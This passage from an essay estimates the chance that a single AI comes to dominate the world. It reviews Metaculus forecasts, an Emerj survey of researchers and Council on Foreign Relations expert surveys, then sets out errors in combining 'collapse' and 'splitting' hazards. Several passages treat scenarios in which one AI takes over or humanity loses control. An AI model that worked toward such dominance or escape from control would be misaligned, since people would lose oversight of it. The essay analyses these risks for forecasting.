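The published forecasts mostly concern the first transition. *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, resolves as yes if the most powerful AI system accounts for more than half of world economic output within five years of the first deployment of transformative AI. Transformative AI here means AI that raises economic growth to 20 to 30 per cent a year. In October 2024, 54 forecasters put the chance at 50 per cent, with a spread of 17 to 74. By November 2025, 59 forecasters put it at 33 per cent. A fall this large in about a year suggests that the forecasters had little firm evidence.

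A share of output is also an imperfect measure of control, since an enforcer that controlled every other AI might produce almost nothing. The forecast also covers only five years. A 33 per cent chance over five years equals about 7.7 per cent a year, and if that rate continued for a century, the chance of a world without a singleton at the end would be 0.03 per cent, which the forecasters did not predict. Their figure is better used for the first transition alone, in place of the 30 per cent in the example above.

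Similar questions have produced much lower numbers. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world* (2024) is about the world economy. It stood at 3 per cent in July 2025, with 58 forecasters and a spread of 1 to 14 per cent, and at 6 per cent that November. The 59 forecasters who answered will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (2024) also put the chance at 6 per cent that month. Both questions belong to Metaculus' series *Five Years After AGI* (2024), in which forecasters assume that AGI has not caused human extinction unless a question indicates otherwise, so the forecasts exclude any world in which one AI took over and killed everyone. A dominant AI might also belong to a government or to nobody, so the odds of a singleton could be higher than these odds for companies.

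For *Will Artificial Intelligence Form a Singleton*, the research company Emerj asked 32 AI researchers with doctorates whether AI would unite or fragment, without setting a time limit. Unity meant that one intelligence would eventually direct the other AIs or the creation of new ones. About 58 per cent expected fragmentation, 21 per cent expected unity, and 21 per cent said neither or both. These percentages fit 14, 5 and 5 people out of 24, so some of the 32 may not have answered. Even if the 24 had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with anywhere from about 7 to 42 per cent of researchers expecting unity.

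The researchers' reasons are more useful than the percentages. The most common reason for expecting fragmentation was competition between companies and between countries. Those who expected unity pointed to shared algorithms, more efficient use of resources or winner-take-all markets. None of the researchers who expected intelligence to increase gradually predicted unity, which fits the view that small leads are hard to turn into control. Tijn van der Zant told Emerj that AI would both fragment and unite, and that probably neither process would win. In the two-hazard model, this means both hazards stay above zero.

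The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked foreign policy experts what they expected in 2035. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses from 30 April to 16 June 2026. The questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked how concentrated the ability to build frontier AI would be, on a scale from two or three actors to dozens. About 46 per cent expected this ability to be concentrated and 54 per cent expected it to spread. The survey gives no probability for a singleton because the scale started at two actors.

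*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that only 10 per cent of respondents chose a score near the middle. Brandt and Segal suggest that one group expects better AI to keep requiring more data and computing power, which few can afford, while the other expects breakthroughs that make it cheap. The average answer would therefore describe a future that hardly any of them foresee. Averaging two hazards creates the same problem when we are unsure which model is right.

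The sample was far from representative, since 84 per cent of the respondents who gave their location were in North America. Answers also differed greatly by age, with 61 per cent of those aged 35 to 49 expecting concentration but only 32 per cent of those aged 65 or over. More than 80 per cent of all respondents expected international AI governance to be closer to fragmented than to coherent, which is some evidence against a singleton by treaty before 2035. In the Atlantic Council's survey *Welcome to 2036*, 7 per cent of experts expected the United States to be the dominant power in 2036 and 4 per cent expected China to be. But those answers are about states, and a world with several strong states could still contain one dominant AI.

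### Errors in combining the answers

The two hazards should not be treated as independent, because the same change can affect both. Suppose new ways of dispersing machines halve the collapse hazard to 0.5 per cent and double the splitting hazard to 0.4 per cent. The long-run multipolar share then rises from 17 to 44 per cent. Changing only the collapse hazard would give 29 per cent. The estimator can catch this mistake by changing one assumption about attack or defence and checking whether both hazard estimates change.

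Counting a treaty order as multipolar can change an estimate even more. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives about 17 per cent to a unipolar outcome, 25 per cent to a multipolar one and 58 per cent to an existential catastrophe, in which humanity is destroyed or loses control. In one of its multipolar scenarios, the nuclear powers move all frontier AI development into one complex and build a single superintelligence to serve them jointly. That is a singleton if no country could leave and keep a comparable AI. The catastrophes may also leave one AI in control. If half of the multipolar outcomes and half of the catastrophes are really singletons, the chance of a singleton rises from 17 per cent to about 58. Estimators can check for this error by trying to name, for each supposedly multipolar outcome, an AI that could leave and survive. If they can't name one, they have misclassified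 the outcome.

The same forecast calls an outcome multipolar if no nation gains a decisive strategic advantage before the end of this century. That is a reasonable definition for policy, but a short period of safety is weak evidence about a long one. If several AIs coexisted for 50 years, a hazard of 1 per cent a year would still be plausible, because it leaves a 61 per cent chance of 50 years without a singleton. Even a hazard of nearly 6 per cent would leave a 5 per cent chance. The balance among the Chinese states lasted more than four centuries before Qin ended it. If the 50 years included no major technological leap, they would also be very little evidence about what happens during one. An estimator can check whether the record is long enough by repeating the calculation with the highest hazard consistent with it. If the chance of avoiding a singleton for 1,000 years falls from near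 certainty to almost nothing, the record is too short to support a claim of long-run safety.
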